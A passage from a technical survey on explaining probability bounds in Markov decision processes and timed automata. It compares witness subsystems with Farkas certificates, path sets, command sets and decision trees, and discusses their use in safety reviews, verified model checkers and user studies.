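If the robot must deliver within ten minutes, the model needs a clock. A probabilistic timed automaton has a finite number of locations and clocks. Each location has an invariant, a condition on the clocks that must hold while the system is there, and each action has a guard, a condition under which it is available. Actions can also reset clocks to zero. A state consists of a location and the exact value of every clock. Location a at 3.2 minutes and location a at 3.21 minutes are therefore different states. Because there are uncountably many states, a certificate cannot list one number for each.

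*Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* (Jantsch, Funke and Baier, 2020) restores the link by grouping equivalent states. Guards and invariants compare clocks, or differences between clocks, only with whole numbers. With one clock, all values strictly between 3 and 4 therefore allow the same actions. The system can also reach the same groups from each of these values by waiting, though the waiting times may differ. For example, reaching 4.1 takes 0.9 minutes from 3.2 and 0.4 minutes from 3.7. For clock values from 0 to 10, this gives 21 groups per location: the eleven whole numbers and the ten intervals between them.

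The groups form a finite MDP, the quotient, with the same minimal and maximal probabilities of reaching goal as the timed model. An ordinary Farkas certificate for the quotient marks the groups that matter. To obtain a timed subsystem, Jantsch and colleagues give each location the tightest invariant that includes all its marked groups. If the marked groups are the value 3 and the interval between 5 and 6, the invariant allows every clock value from 3 up to, but not including, 6. The extra values this lets in are not needed but do no harm.

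Universal bounds again need stricter rules. Suppose route β opens only after two minutes. Shortening the time allowed in s0 to less than two minutes would force the robot to take α, just as deleting β would. A universal witness must therefore keep every action and let the clocks run for as long as the original model permits. For the existential bound, analysts may tighten invariants and guards freely. Both kinds of witness require that every run in which time goes on forever reaches goal or fail. A deadline guarantees this if missing it counts as failure.

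Jantsch and colleagues compare the sizes of timed witnesses in three ways:

- **Locations:** the witness with fewer locations is smaller.
- **Strength of invariants:** one witness is smaller than another if it uses only locations of the other and allows no additional clock values in any of them.
- **Volume:** the witness with the smaller total volume of allowed clock values is smaller. With one clock, this is the total length of the allowed intervals.

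The second comparison can leave two witnesses unranked. Suppose one allows clock values from 2 to 10 in a and from 5 to 10 in b, while the other allows values from 6 to 10 in a and from 3 to 10 in b. Neither contains the other, but their volumes are 13 and 11. Volume can also be misleading, because a witness that allows only exact moments has volume 0 however many locations it has.

An integer program minimises the number of locations using one binary variable per location, as in the search for few labels. Volume is harder to minimise because the volume of a region in many dimensions is hard to compute. Even deciding which of two given witnesses has the smaller volume is PP-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. The algorithms for all three measures take exponential time in the worst case, and the quotient can be exponentially larger than the timed automaton. Grouping states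 more coarsely makes the quotient smaller, but the paper gives no running times to show how much this helps in practice.

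## Witness subsystems compared with other explanations of a probability bound

Researchers have also explained probability bounds with lists of runs, extracts from a model's source text, and small schedulers drawn as decision trees. Each of these is in some respects easier to read than a list of states. But their designers mostly wanted to find errors or describe controllers, and one scheduler is enough for either. Only a witness subsystem provides the evidence about all schedulers that a reviewer needs for a universal bound.

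### Sets of paths

Han and colleagues use paths as evidence for Markov chains because engineers know how to replay a failing run. They give each transition with probability p the length −log p. Probabilities multiply along a path while these lengths add up, so the most probable path to goal is the shortest one. An algorithm for the k shortest paths lists paths in decreasing order of probability and stops when their total probability exceeds the threshold. The listed paths form a smallest set that exceeds the threshold, and no other set of that size has a higher total probability.

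Loops cause trouble for this method. Take a Markov chain with a single state s0 besides goal and fail. At each step it stays in s0 with probability 1/2, moves to goal with probability 1/4, and moves to fail with probability 1/4. The path that stays k times before reaching goal has probability (1/2)^k · 1/4, so the n most probable paths have a total of

1/2 · (1 − (1/2)^n).

The chain reaches goal with probability 1/2, but every finite set of paths has total probability below 1/2, so no finite set proves Pr(reach goal) ≥ 1/2. The subsystem {s0} does prove it, and its Farkas certificate is the single number z(s0) = 1/2, which satisfies 1/2 ≤ 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2.

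Han and colleagues show that this can happen only when the threshold equals the true probability. If the true probability is higher than the threshold, a finite set of paths is enough. In this chain, for instance, nine paths are enough when λ = 0.499.

A finite set of paths can still be far too large to read. In another small chain, where a run leaves a loop only about once in a hundred rounds, the smallest sufficient set for a threshold near 1 has 689 paths. In the leader election protocol with four computers and four numbers, exceeding a threshold of 0.99 takes about 250,000 paths. Of the 256 possible draws in each round, 216 produce a leader and 40 lead to another round, so there are 216 successful paths with one round, 40 · 216 = 8,640 with two and 345,600 with three. Nearly all of the 250,000 paths have two draws without a leader followed by one that produces a leader, and they differ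 only in the numbers drawn.

Han and colleagues therefore also compress path sets into regular expressions, in which a star stands for any number of repetitions. If r has the value v < 1, then r* has the value 1/(1 − v). The expression for the one-state chain is "stay* goal", with the value 1/(1 − 1/2) · 1/4 = 1/2, so it proves the bound, which no finite list of paths can do. The expression for the leader election example has 260 symbols. If the analyst first merges states that behave identically, the expression has only six symbols for any number of computers, and it describes any number of failed rounds followed by a successful one.

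For example, in a small version of the crowds protocol with two honest members and one corrupt one, the corrupt member identifies the sender by observing it twice. The most probable path to this event has a probability of only 1/9, while the whole expression for this event has a value of 0.274. The expression is also easy to follow, because it describes the corrupt member observing the sender once and then again, with any number of harmless steps before each observation. However, the length of an expression depends on the order in which the algorithm eliminates states, and even approximating the shortest possible length is hard.

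Fault trees, another compact form, are diagrams that break a failure down into combinations of events joined by "and" and "or". Ábrahám and colleagues list a method that builds them from probabilistic counterexamples. For the delivery robot, the event "crash" would have one branch for each place, and each branch would combine arriving there with crashing there. Safety engineers already use this notation, but a tree built from an incomplete set of paths is also incomplete. A fault tree can also hide the role of the scheduler. If one tree covers both routes, the crashes at b and c appear under the same "or", but their probabilities should not be added because they belong to different routes.

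To refute a claim about all schedulers of an MDP, Han and colleagues suggest finding one scheduler that violates it and then listing paths in the Markov chain which that scheduler induces. Proving such a claim this way would require a sufficient set of paths for each scheduler, and there are usually far too many schedulers.

### Commands in the source text

Wimmer and colleagues, who helped develop state-level explanations, argue that both path sets and subsystems are "of limited use in manual debugging". Engineers write a model as a program in a language such as PRISM's, not state by state, and several modules running in parallel can turn a page of text into millions of states. In the first version of this work, published in 2013, Wimmer and colleagues said that nobody had yet explained how engineers could debug a system with the existing kinds of counterexample. They proposed pointing the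 engineer to the part of the program that causes the error.

A PRISM program consists of commands, each with a condition on the variables, called a guard, and one or more updates with fixed probabilities. A command applies in every state that satisfies its guard, so one command can generate thousands of transitions. A critical command set is a set of commands that still violates the requirement after the engineer deletes all the others. To repair the system, the engineer has to change at least one command in the set.

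*Fast Debugging of PRISM Models* (Dehnert, Jansen and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example with six commands in two modules. The system flips a coin and then processes some data, but processing wrongly turns tails into heads with probability 0.01. The claim to be refuted is that the system ends up with processed data and heads with probability at most 0.5. If the system flips once and then processes the data, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.505, which exceeds the bound. Three commands are enough to refute the claim: the coin flip and the two halves of the processing step, one in each module. The refutation does not need the other three, which reset the system or let it idle, although resetting and flipping again after every tails would raise the probability to 1.

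Wimmer and colleagues find the smallest command sets with an integer program that gives each command its own label and minimises the number of labels used. The table compares their results with the smallest state-level subsystems found for the same requirements.

| Model | States | States kept | Commands | Commands kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin, small | 144 | 13 | 14 | 9 |
| Shared coin, large | 784 | 83 | 14 | 9 (minimum at least 6) |
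| CSMA | 1,038 | 540 | 34 | 32 |
| FireWire | 17,190 | 412 | 68 | 28 |
| Wireless LAN, one collision | 96,419 | 7 | 78 | 8 |
| Wireless LAN, two collisions | 96,420 | 121 | 78 | 33 (minimum at least 31) |

Commands have the clearest advantage in the coin models, where nine are enough for both versions, while the state-level explanation grows from 13 states to 83 as the model grows. In the CSMA model, however, the reader still has to study almost the entire program. A simple graph search can achieve part of the reduction in the wireless model with one collision, since only 14 of the 78 commands can affect the result.

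To shorten the text further, the program removes unnecessary updates from the remaining commands and then unnecessary values from the variables. For the wireless model with one collision, this reduces 130 updates to 8 and 110 variable values to 25. For FireWire, the updates fall from 72 to 29, but 342 of 418 variable values remain.

Wimmer and colleagues also tested the method on a planted error. They biased the coin in the shared-coin protocol to give one result with probability 0.8, which raised the probability of a particular outcome from 0.56 to almost 1. For a limit of 0.5, the smallest command set did not include the command that increases the shared counter. The error therefore occurs even if the counter never goes up, which suggests that the coin flip is at fault. The engineer still has to work this out, because the set contains the faulty command along with several correct ones.

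The integer program reached its ten-minute limit on many models. Dehnert and colleagues replaced it with a search that alternates between a logic solver and a model checker. The solver finds a smallest set of commands that satisfies all the conditions known so far, such as that two synchronised commands must appear together. The model checker then computes the maximal probability in the program reduced to those commands. If this probability exceeds the bound, the search ends, and the set is a smallest one because the solver tries smaller sets first. Otherwise, the search rules out the set, derives further conditions from its failure, and repeats. The search was up to 100,000 times faster than the integer program and worked on models with millions of states.

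Each of these command sets refutes a claim by providing one scheduler that violates it. Command sets cannot prove in the same way that a bound holds for every scheduler, because deleting a command removes an action, which can make the system look safer than it is.

SWITSS, the program by Jantsch and colleagues, can also group the states of a universal witness by label, so the case against long lists of states does not rule out subsystems. To count commands, an analyst can label each state with all the commands available there. All the commands of every kept state then count towards the witness's size, and each kept state retains all its actions. If the delivery robot's program has one command per row of its transition table, the universal witness {s0, a, b} uses four of the five commands. Because every command available in a kept state counts, a universal witness may need many more commands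 than a counterexample does.

### Small schedulers as decision trees

In *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) object that neither subsystems nor command sets focus on decisions, and that a counterexample made of commands does not always exist. But whenever the requirement fails, the full program is such a counterexample. The risk is that there may be none that is much smaller, as in the CSMA model.

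Their alternative is to present the scheduler itself as a decision tree. Each inner node contains a test on the model's variables, such as "x ≤ 2", and each leaf names an action. They accept a scheduler slightly below the optimum if it is much simpler, since an engineer learns more from a short description of an almost-worst case than from a huge description of the worst one. The method has three steps:

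1. Compute a nearly optimal scheduler, which may leave several good actions open in a state.
2. Give each state an importance based on how likely the scheduler is to visit it on the way to the target.
3. Learn a decision tree from these choices, giving more weight to important states.

The resulting trees had only several dozen nodes, even for some models too large to fit in memory. However, the method could ignore a decision that mattered. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learned tree could exceed the permitted error ε, in which case the user had to start again with other settings.

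Their own program guarantees that the probability under the tree is within ε of the optimum. It has Storm compute the optimal probability and an optimal scheduler, then collects acceptable actions for each state. It cannot accept every action with the optimal value, because two such actions may send the system back and forth between two states forever. For reachability, an action must therefore have some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal. Where all actions are equally good, the tree may also choose among them at random.

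Next, the program discards states in which the decision hardly matters. One of its measures is agency, the difference between the maximal and minimal probability of reaching goal from a state. The delivery robot's starting state s0 has agency 0.92 − 0.905 = 0.015, and the other places have agency 0. With ε = 0.02, the program could discard s0 and leave the choice of route out of the tree. But such a tree does not support the existential bound Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ 0.91, because it allows β, which delivers with probability only 0.905. Supporting a threshold λ requires an ε no larger than Pr^max(reach goal) − λ, which is 0.01 here.

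The program then learns a tree from the remaining decisions, using guards from the source text as possible tests. It may stop early or prune branches, which could make the error too large, so Storm recomputes the probability under the finished tree. If the error exceeds ε, the program learns a new tree with less early stopping and pruning.

In one example, a robot on a sloping grid must reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it south instead. The program's predecessor, dtControl 2, used 33 nodes to describe an optimal scheduler. Leaving out irrelevant decisions reduced this to 21 without any loss of probability. With ε = 0.001, five nodes were enough to describe a scheduler that sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down. The small loss of probability comes from the robot occasionally sliding into an obstacle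 on the way up.

Kinská and colleagues tested 38 models, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They count trees with at most 15 nodes as small enough to explain a scheduler, but this limit is a convention and does not come from a test with readers. The program produced such trees for 15 models with ε = 0, for 28 with ε = 10^−6, and for 30 with ε = 0.01, where 18 of the trees had a single node. On 12 models, the best trees were more than a hundred times smaller than those of dtControl 2. These figures use the best of twelve configurations for each model, so a user who runs only one should expect larger trees.

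Some of the largest reductions in decision tree size occur where decisions make no difference. For a mutual exclusion protocol with five processes, dtControl 2 produced a tree with 171,373 nodes and the new program produced one with a single node, because the optimal probability is 1 in every reachable state. For a protocol where ten processes pass tokens around until one token remains, the new program produced an empty tree, because every scheduler succeeds with probability 1. The empty tree shows only that no choice matters. A universal witness for that bound of 1 must account for the success of every run, so it must contain every state that the system can reach before it succeeds.

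A decision tree is good for describing what a controller should do, but it doesn't contain the probabilities that lead to the bound. To check the bound, a reviewer has to combine the tree with the model and recompute the probability, and even then the result applies to only one scheduler.

### The forms side by side

The table compares the forms as evidence for a lower bound on the probability of reaching goal. When a form is used as a counterexample, reaching goal is the bad event.

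| Form | Does it prove the bound? | Does it cover every scheduler? | What does its size count? | What must the reader already know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of paths | Yes, if a finite set is enough | No | Runs | What the states mean |
| Regular expression | Yes, once evaluated | No | Symbols | The states and the notation |
| Fault tree | Only with the paths behind it | No | Events and gates | Fault-tree notation |
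| Command set | Yes, after model checking | No | Commands | The modelling language |
| Decision tree | Yes, after model checking | No | Nodes | The variables and actions |
| Witness subsystem | Yes, with a Farkas certificate | Yes, for universal bounds | States, transitions or labels | What the states and probabilities mean |

The sizes of these explanations are not directly comparable. In the wireless model with one collision, the state-level explanation has seven states and the command-level one has eight commands, but these commands may generate many more than seven states. The engineer who wrote the commands may still find them easier to read, while someone who has never seen the program may prefer seven states with a sentence about each. The tests in decision trees also vary, from a simple comparison to a long formula, and Kinská and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity affects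 how easy a tree is to understand.

A reviewer checking a universal bound has little choice but to use a witness subsystem, because the other forms of explanation leave some schedulers unexamined. Those forms can still show why a stronger claim would fail. For example, the two crash paths under β explain better than any subsystem why the delivery robot's makers do not promise a crash probability of at most 0.06.

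### Combining a witness with another form

A tree-learning program can use a witness to choose which states to ignore. Kinská and colleagues propose connecting their program to SWITSS for this purpose, but leave it to future work. Under the theory of witnesses, an analyst could keep the error within ε by setting λ = Pr^max(reach goal) − ε and finding a witness for this existential bound, together with a scheduler that meets the bound inside the witness. The tree then has to reproduce that scheduler's choices only in the states of the witness. It may pick any action in other states, because the bound holds even if the system fails as soon as it leaves the witness.

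The reviewer would then receive the tree, which describes what the controller does, and the witness as evidence that this behavior meets the probability bound. With a Farkas certificate for the witness, restricted to the tree's choices, the reviewer could also check the bound without rerunning the model checker.

The order of the two steps matters because the best scheduler may not have the smallest witness. If the delivery robot's makers draw the tree first, its single leaf is α, and the witness for λ = 0.85 needs one more state than it would with β. If they search for the witness first, the leaf is β, which gives a smaller explanation but a lower delivery probability. Makers who intend to build in α should therefore accept the extra state.

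## Using a witness in a safety review

Suppose the makers of the delivery robot tell a reviewer that it crashes with probability at most 0.15 under every scheduler. They provide the full model, the witness {s0, a, b} and the certificate **z** = (0.855, 0.95, 0.8, 0). The reviewer can check whether this evidence proves the claim without knowing how the makers found it or running their software.

### Checking the evidence

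The claim follows from Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ 0.85, so the reviewer has to confirm this bound. That takes five checks:

1. The transitions between kept states, and from them to goal, have the same probabilities as in the full model.
2. Every kept state still has all its actions.
3. All probability that led to omitted states now leads to fail.
4. No scheduler can keep the robot among the kept states forever.
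5. The certificate satisfies its inequalities, and z(s0) is at least 0.85.

For the first three, the reviewer compares the two models row by row.

| Row | Full model | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| s0, α | a 0.8, b 0.2 | a 0.8, b 0.2 |
| s0, β | a 0.9, c 0.1 | a 0.9, fail 0.1 |
| a, drive on | goal 0.95, fail 0.05 | goal 0.95, fail 0.05 |
| b, drive on | goal 0.8, fail 0.2 | goal 0.8, fail 0.2 |

Skipping a check can lead reviewers to accept bad evidence. If the makers had dropped route α, the two states s0 and a would seem to prove the claim, because β delivers through a with probability 0.855. The claim would still be true, but it would be unproven for α. A mistake in the third check can make a false claim look proved. Suppose the makers omit b and c and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Both routes would then lead to a with certainty, and the robot would seem to crash with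 probability 0.05, although the true worst case is 0.095.

The fourth check only has to cover the kept states, because a run that leaves them already counts as a crash. The robot never returns to a state, so it passes this check immediately. For a witness with loops, the makers can supply ranks like those Baier and colleagues use for end components.

A program can combine most of this work by taking the rows of the kept states directly from the full model, inserting 0 for every omitted state, and testing the inequalities. It can skip the rows of the omitted states, because their inequalities always hold. The work therefore grows with the number of actions in the kept states, however large the rest of the model is.

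How much of the review a person can do depends on the size of the witness.

| Step | Delivery robot | Witness with hundreds of states |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether goal and fail match the requirement | Person | Person |
| Generate the full model from its source text | Person | Machine |
| Compare kept rows and actions with the full model | Person | Machine |
| Rule out endless runs among the kept states | Person | Machine |
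| Check the inequalities | Person | Machine |
| Judge whether the probabilities fit the real system | Person | Person |

### The price of a tighter claim

The makers could have claimed a bound below 0.15, down to the true worst case of 0.095. A tighter bound needs a larger witness and relies on more of the model's probabilities.

| Claimed limit on crashes | Smallest witness | States | Probabilities the proof relies on |
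|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.095 | None, the claim is false | – | – |
| From 0.095 up to 0.145 | {s0, a, b, c} | 4 | 7 |
| From 0.145 up to 0.24 | {s0, a, b} | 3 | 5 |
| From 0.24 up to 1 | {s0, a} | 2 | 3 |

Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

If the requirement is 0.15, the makers can meet it by proving 0.145 instead of 0.095, which leaves the reviewer one state fewer to understand. They can still report that the model checker computed 0.095, as long as they make clear that the witness proves only 0.145. Loosening a claim shrinks the witness only when it crosses one of the steps in the table. A limit of 0.23 needs the same three states as 0.15, so it would reduce the safety margin without simplifying the review. In a larger model, the makers can find the steps by running a heuristic search at several thresholds.

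A tighter bound may also require a different witness rather than a larger one. In a small two-branch example from Jantsch and colleagues, raising the threshold of an existential bound from 0.1 to 0.3 moves the smallest witness to the other branch. For the universal bound, a witness at threshold 0.3 already needs every state.

Makers often cannot choose a looser bound because a standard fixes it. In *Safety Analysis of an Airbag System using Probabilistic FMEA*, Aljazzar, Fischer and colleagues apply a limit of 10^−8 per hour to airbags that inflate without a crash, as a draft of ISO 26262 required for the strictest safety level. With this limit, the successful runs through omitted states can have a total probability of at most 10^−8 under any scheduler, so a universal witness must contain practically everything the system does in normal operation. It can leave out rare side branches, but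 in many models it will be too large to read state by state.

### Sufficient states and causes

The states of a witness are sufficient for the bound, but they may not be necessary for it, and they do not show what causes crashes. *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022) belongs to a separate line of work, which starts from the idea that a cause makes its effect more likely. In the robot example, b and c meet this condition. Under α, the robot crashes with probability 0.08 overall but 0.2 after reaching b. Under β, the probability rises from 0.095 to 0.5 after the robot reaches c. Reaching state a lowers it to 0.05 on either route. The witness contains a and b but not c, so membership in the witness does not distinguish causes from other states.

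The witness also does not show engineers where to improve the robot. Making *b* perfectly safe would leave the worst case at 0.095, because β does not pass through *b*. Making *c* perfectly safe would lower it only to 0.08, because α would then be the worse route. The best place to improve is *a*, even though it is already the safest, because making it perfectly safe would lower the worst case to 0.05.

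The witness is still just as strong as evidence for approval, because a reviewer deciding whether the robot meets its limit needs only sufficient grounds. Only an engineer who wants to change the robot needs the causes.

A reviewer can test whether a state is indispensable by deleting only that state and checking whether the bound still holds. If it holds, the rest of the model is a witness. If it fails, every witness must contain the state, because deleting more states can never raise the probability of reaching goal. At λ = 0.85, deleting either a or b breaks the universal bound, but deleting c does not.

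### When several witnesses are equally small

The existential bound Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ 0.9 has two smallest witnesses: {s0, a, b}, where route α delivers with probability 0.92, and {s0, a, c}, where route β delivers with probability 0.905. Apart from s0, the test identifies only a as indispensable. A reviewer who sees just one witness could wrongly conclude that the state it leaves out is irrelevant.

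The choice between the two witnesses matters because they require different routes, and the makers have to build the matching scheduler into the robot. The reviewer should therefore ask which scheduler belongs to the witness and whether the finished robot uses it.

When several witnesses prove the same bound, the makers can also pick the one that suits them, such as one that avoids a component with a bad test record. This can't make a false bound look true, but it can influence where the reviewer looks. The same freedom is useful if the makers disclose how they used it. For example, they could use the weighted labels of Wimmer and colleagues to give poorly tested components a high weight and so steer the search toward a witness made of parts with good data.

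### Hazards outside the witness

The witness for the robot's guarantee leaves out c, the most dangerous place in the model. This is typical, because a state from which the system often fails contributes little to the probability of success and can be omitted with little loss. A reviewer who reads only the witness may not learn that half the robot's visits to c end in a crash.

This doesn't invalidate the bound, since the proof counts every visit to c as a crash. But a single probability covers all crashes, whatever their severity. If a crash at a or b only damages the parcel, while a crash at c can injure someone, the reviewer should ask for a separate bound on injuries, where only crashes at c count as fail and every other outcome counts as goal.

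Route α never causes an injury in this version, and β causes one with probability 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05. If the makers claim that injuries have probability at most 0.05, the witness must contain c, because without it the whole 0.1 would count as injuries. If they claim only that the probability is at most 0.1, {s0, a, b} is again enough. So even with a separate bound for injuries, the witness can omit the dangerous place if the bound is loose.

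The makers can remedy this by listing, next to the witness, each omitted state with a high probability of failure, along with that probability and the highest probability with which any scheduler reaches the state. For state c, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. In a small model, the reviewer can also find these states in the drawing that SWITSS produces.

### Whether the model fits the system

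The five checks so far compare the witness only with the model, so they cannot show whether the model matches the real robot. If the robot has a third route that the model lacks, all five checks succeed and the guarantee may still be false.

The airbag study shows how many judgements a realistic model can contain. The sensors deliver whole numbers from −512 to 511, which would have made the model too large for PRISM, so Aljazzar and colleagues reduced them to four categories, such as normal driving and frontal crash. They treated each microcontroller as a single unit with one failure rate, which its supplier had determined. They assumed constant failure rates, on the grounds that the manufacturer filters out early failures in testing and that the car is no longer in use when its parts wear out. Nobody had data on how often a microcontroller sends the firing signal late, so the manufacturer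 suggested using half the normal failure rate.

A witness can shorten the list of such assumptions a reviewer has to examine, since the bound does not depend on what happens in omitted states. For the robot, the proof relies on five probabilities instead of seven, but it may tolerate less error in those five. The witness {s0, a, b} proves the limit of 0.15 only if β leads to c in at most 10.5% of trips, because the proof counts all these trips as crashes. If the reviewer also accepts the figure of 0.5 for c, the limit holds as long as β leads to c in at most about 22% of trips.

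This difference affects how much testing the makers need. If the true rate is 10%, showing that it is below 10.5% with a margin of two standard errors takes about 13,000 test trips. Showing that it is below 22% takes only a few dozen, although the makers must then also test what happens at c. A slightly larger witness can therefore need fewer tests. Before approving the robot, the reviewer should ask how far each probability in the witness could move before an inequality fails.

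### Trust in the arithmetic

A program that checks a certificate can itself make rounding errors. Funke and colleagues found rare deviations in their PRISM checks, all below 10^−8, and attributed them to floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers to limited precision. An error of this size would not matter for the robot's witness, which exceeds its threshold by 0.005. It could matter in the airbag study, where the permitted probability of unintended deployment in an hour is itself 10^−8.

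Ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent 9/10 or 19/20 exactly, so a computer that uses them might reject a valid certificate whose inequalities hold with equality. Exact fractions avoid this problem. With them, the tightest inequality in the robot's certificate is 171/200 ≤ 9/10 · 19/20, which holds with equality, and 171/200 is more than the required 170/200.

Chatterjee and colleagues developed certificates that a program can check in exact arithmetic. For a universal lower bound, their fixed-point certificate gives each state s a value x(s) and a rank r(s). The values satisfy the same inequalities as in a Farkas certificate. The ranks are whole numbers or infinity, and they show that no scheduler can rule out reaching goal:

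- The state goal has rank 0.
- If r(s) is finite, every action in s has at least one possible next state with a lower rank.
- If r(s) is infinite, x(s) must be 0.

The robot's makers can reuse the values 0.855, 0.95, 0.8 and 0. They give s0 rank 2, a and b rank 1, and c an infinite rank. If s0 had the extra action "wait", which leads only back to s0, no finite rank for s0 would satisfy the second condition. The value of s0 would then have to be 0, and the false bound would fail the test. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to check separately for endless runs.

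The name comes from the mathematics behind the proof. An operation on vectors replaces each state's value with the lowest average over its actions. The minimal probabilities are a fixed point of this operation, meaning that it leaves them unchanged. A model with end components can have other fixed points, whose values are too high. If the operation also sets the value to 0 in every state from which some scheduler can avoid goal altogether, the minimal probabilities are the only fixed point. If this modified operation does not lower any entry of a vector, the entries are valid lower bounds on the minimal probabilities.

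The states with positive values again form a witness. If a scheduler could keep the system among them forever, one of the states it kept visiting would have the lowest rank. But the chosen action there could lead to a state with a still lower rank, which is a contradiction.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved the soundness of their certificates in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They used the same proofs to generate a certificate checker that computes with exact fractions. They also extended Storm to produce certificates and tried it on 447 benchmark instances, with a 15-minute limit for each. The table compares policy iteration, which they ran in exact arithmetic, with interval iteration, which uses floating-point numbers to approach the true probabilities from below and above.

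| Method | Valid certificates | Invalid certificates | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration, exact | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding and smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Safe rounding always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Smoothing mixes a little of the old value into each new one, which leaves more slack in the inequalities. An invalid certificate leaves the reviewer without a proof, but the computed probability may still be close to correct, since a tiny rounding error can break an inequality. Exact policy iteration and the last method together certified 396 of the 447 instances. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Checking certificates also helped Chatterjee and colleagues find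 bugs in their additions to Storm.

These certificates normally contain the values of the full model, so most have few zeros and do not identify a small witness. The makers could find a witness with SWITSS and then compute an exact certificate for that subsystem. The exact certificate would remove any rounding errors introduced by the search.

### Verified model checkers

Researchers can prove that the model checker itself is correct instead of checking each result. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did this for interval iteration in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Their Isabelle proof covers both the mathematics and the low-level code, including safe rounding. They built the code into mcsta, another probabilistic model checker, and found it about as fast as unverified versions on 49 benchmark instances with between one million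 and 100 million states.

Value iteration is the most widely used method, but its usual stopping rule can produce arbitrarily wrong results. Researchers have designed sound replacements, but the published description of one contains an omission that caused problems on only 1 of 78 benchmark models, so testing on a handful of examples would probably have missed it.

Other parts of the software need proofs too. Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich, in *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs*, gave the first machine-checked proof of an algorithm that finds maximal end components. Kohlen (2025), in the software artifact for *A Fast and Verified Probabilistic Model Checking Pipeline*, published proofs and code that also cover preparing the model for minimal probabilities, which universal bounds concern. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) extends this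 kind of work to another method of analysis.

Neither approach yet covers the whole path from the engineers' source text to the result. Chatterjee and colleagues had not verified the program that builds the MDP or the one that reads it into their checker. Kohlen and colleagues likewise assume that mcsta supplies a well-formed model. If such a program dropped an action from s0, a verified algorithm would correctly analyse the wrong MDP. A reviewer would notice the missing action by comparing the few rows of a small witness with the source text by hand, which nobody can do for a million states.

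### Uses in real projects

No published safety review appears to have relied on a witness subsystem to show that a probability bound holds. In the closest documented case, the airbag study with the car-parts supplier TRW Automotive, researchers used a critical subsystem to explain why a design exceeded its limit.

The study was part of a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each component can fail and with what consequences. In the older of two designs, a single microcontroller reads the sensors and controls both a power switch and a firing circuit. Aljazzar and colleagues found that this design could exceed the limit of 10^−8 per hour if several components were prone to failure. They then generated a subsystem with enough paths to an unintended deployment to refute the bound. The model had 6,618 states, and the search took about 50 minutes.

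Microcontroller failures contributed most of the probability in the subsystem, even though the firing circuit was the least reliable component. Cases in which more than one component broke down contributed little. These findings are consistent with the analysis of TRW's newer design, which has a second microcontroller and met the limit.

The study differs from a review of the robot's guarantee. Its model was a continuous-time Markov chain, which has no scheduler. The bound was false, and the purpose was to find out what to redesign. The result therefore supports using subsystems for diagnosis, but the study did not test whether a reviewer can approve a system based on a witness.

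It gives some idea of what engineers find easy. The subsystem was drawn as a graph, with its states outlined in red and each failure state shown as a diamond sized by its probability, so that users could see the main problem before reading any details. TRW's engineers learned PRISM's modelling language quickly but considered the logic for stating requirements "exotic".

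## What studies with people show about explanations of this kind

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand a probability bound better with a witness or critical subsystem than with the full model. A small part of a model is plausibly easier to understand than the whole, but the evidence for this is indirect and comes from experiments with related material, such as logical specifications, lists of rules and summaries of what robots do.

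### Reading a claim about every possible run

A universal bound is a claim about everything the system might do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people reason about such claims in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on behaviour over time. Their 62 participants each saw maps of a capture-the-flag game with specifications that limited the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether blue would win under every plan that obeyed the specification, whether some permitted plan would lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

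Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They were usually right when the specification guaranteed a win, and usually wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reader who did this with the delivery robot might try only β and accept {s0, a} as a universal witness.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (the rank correlation was 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The specifications came as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants liked the English text best, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy.

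In a follow-up also entitled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make 55 participants think harder. Before answering, two groups had to draw three winning paths to approve a specification or one losing path to reject it. One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether its paths obeyed the specification. Accuracy was 67% with drawing and feedback, 66% with drawing alone, and 62% in a control group that drew nothing, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences between the groups were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

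People who wrongly approved a specification that allowed a loss had often drawn paths that obeyed it. They could apply the rules, but their examples showed only that blue could win. One participant looked for failures instead and "imagined my robot was 'suicidal'", much as a worst-case scheduler picks the actions most likely to lead to a loss.

These error rates suggest that reviewers should not judge a universal witness by tracing a few runs through it. They do not predict how often a reviewer would accept an invalid witness, because a program can check a Farkas certificate for every action. Hurley and colleagues propose that software show people the borderline cases. For a witness, this could mean highlighting the worst scheduler in the subsystem, which for the robot is β. Neither experiment involved probabilities, and many participants had no background in logic.

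A reviewer also has to decide whether the formal claim matches the requirement stated in words. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of translation in linear temporal logic. The table shows how many answers were wrong in three of their four rounds.

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
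| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

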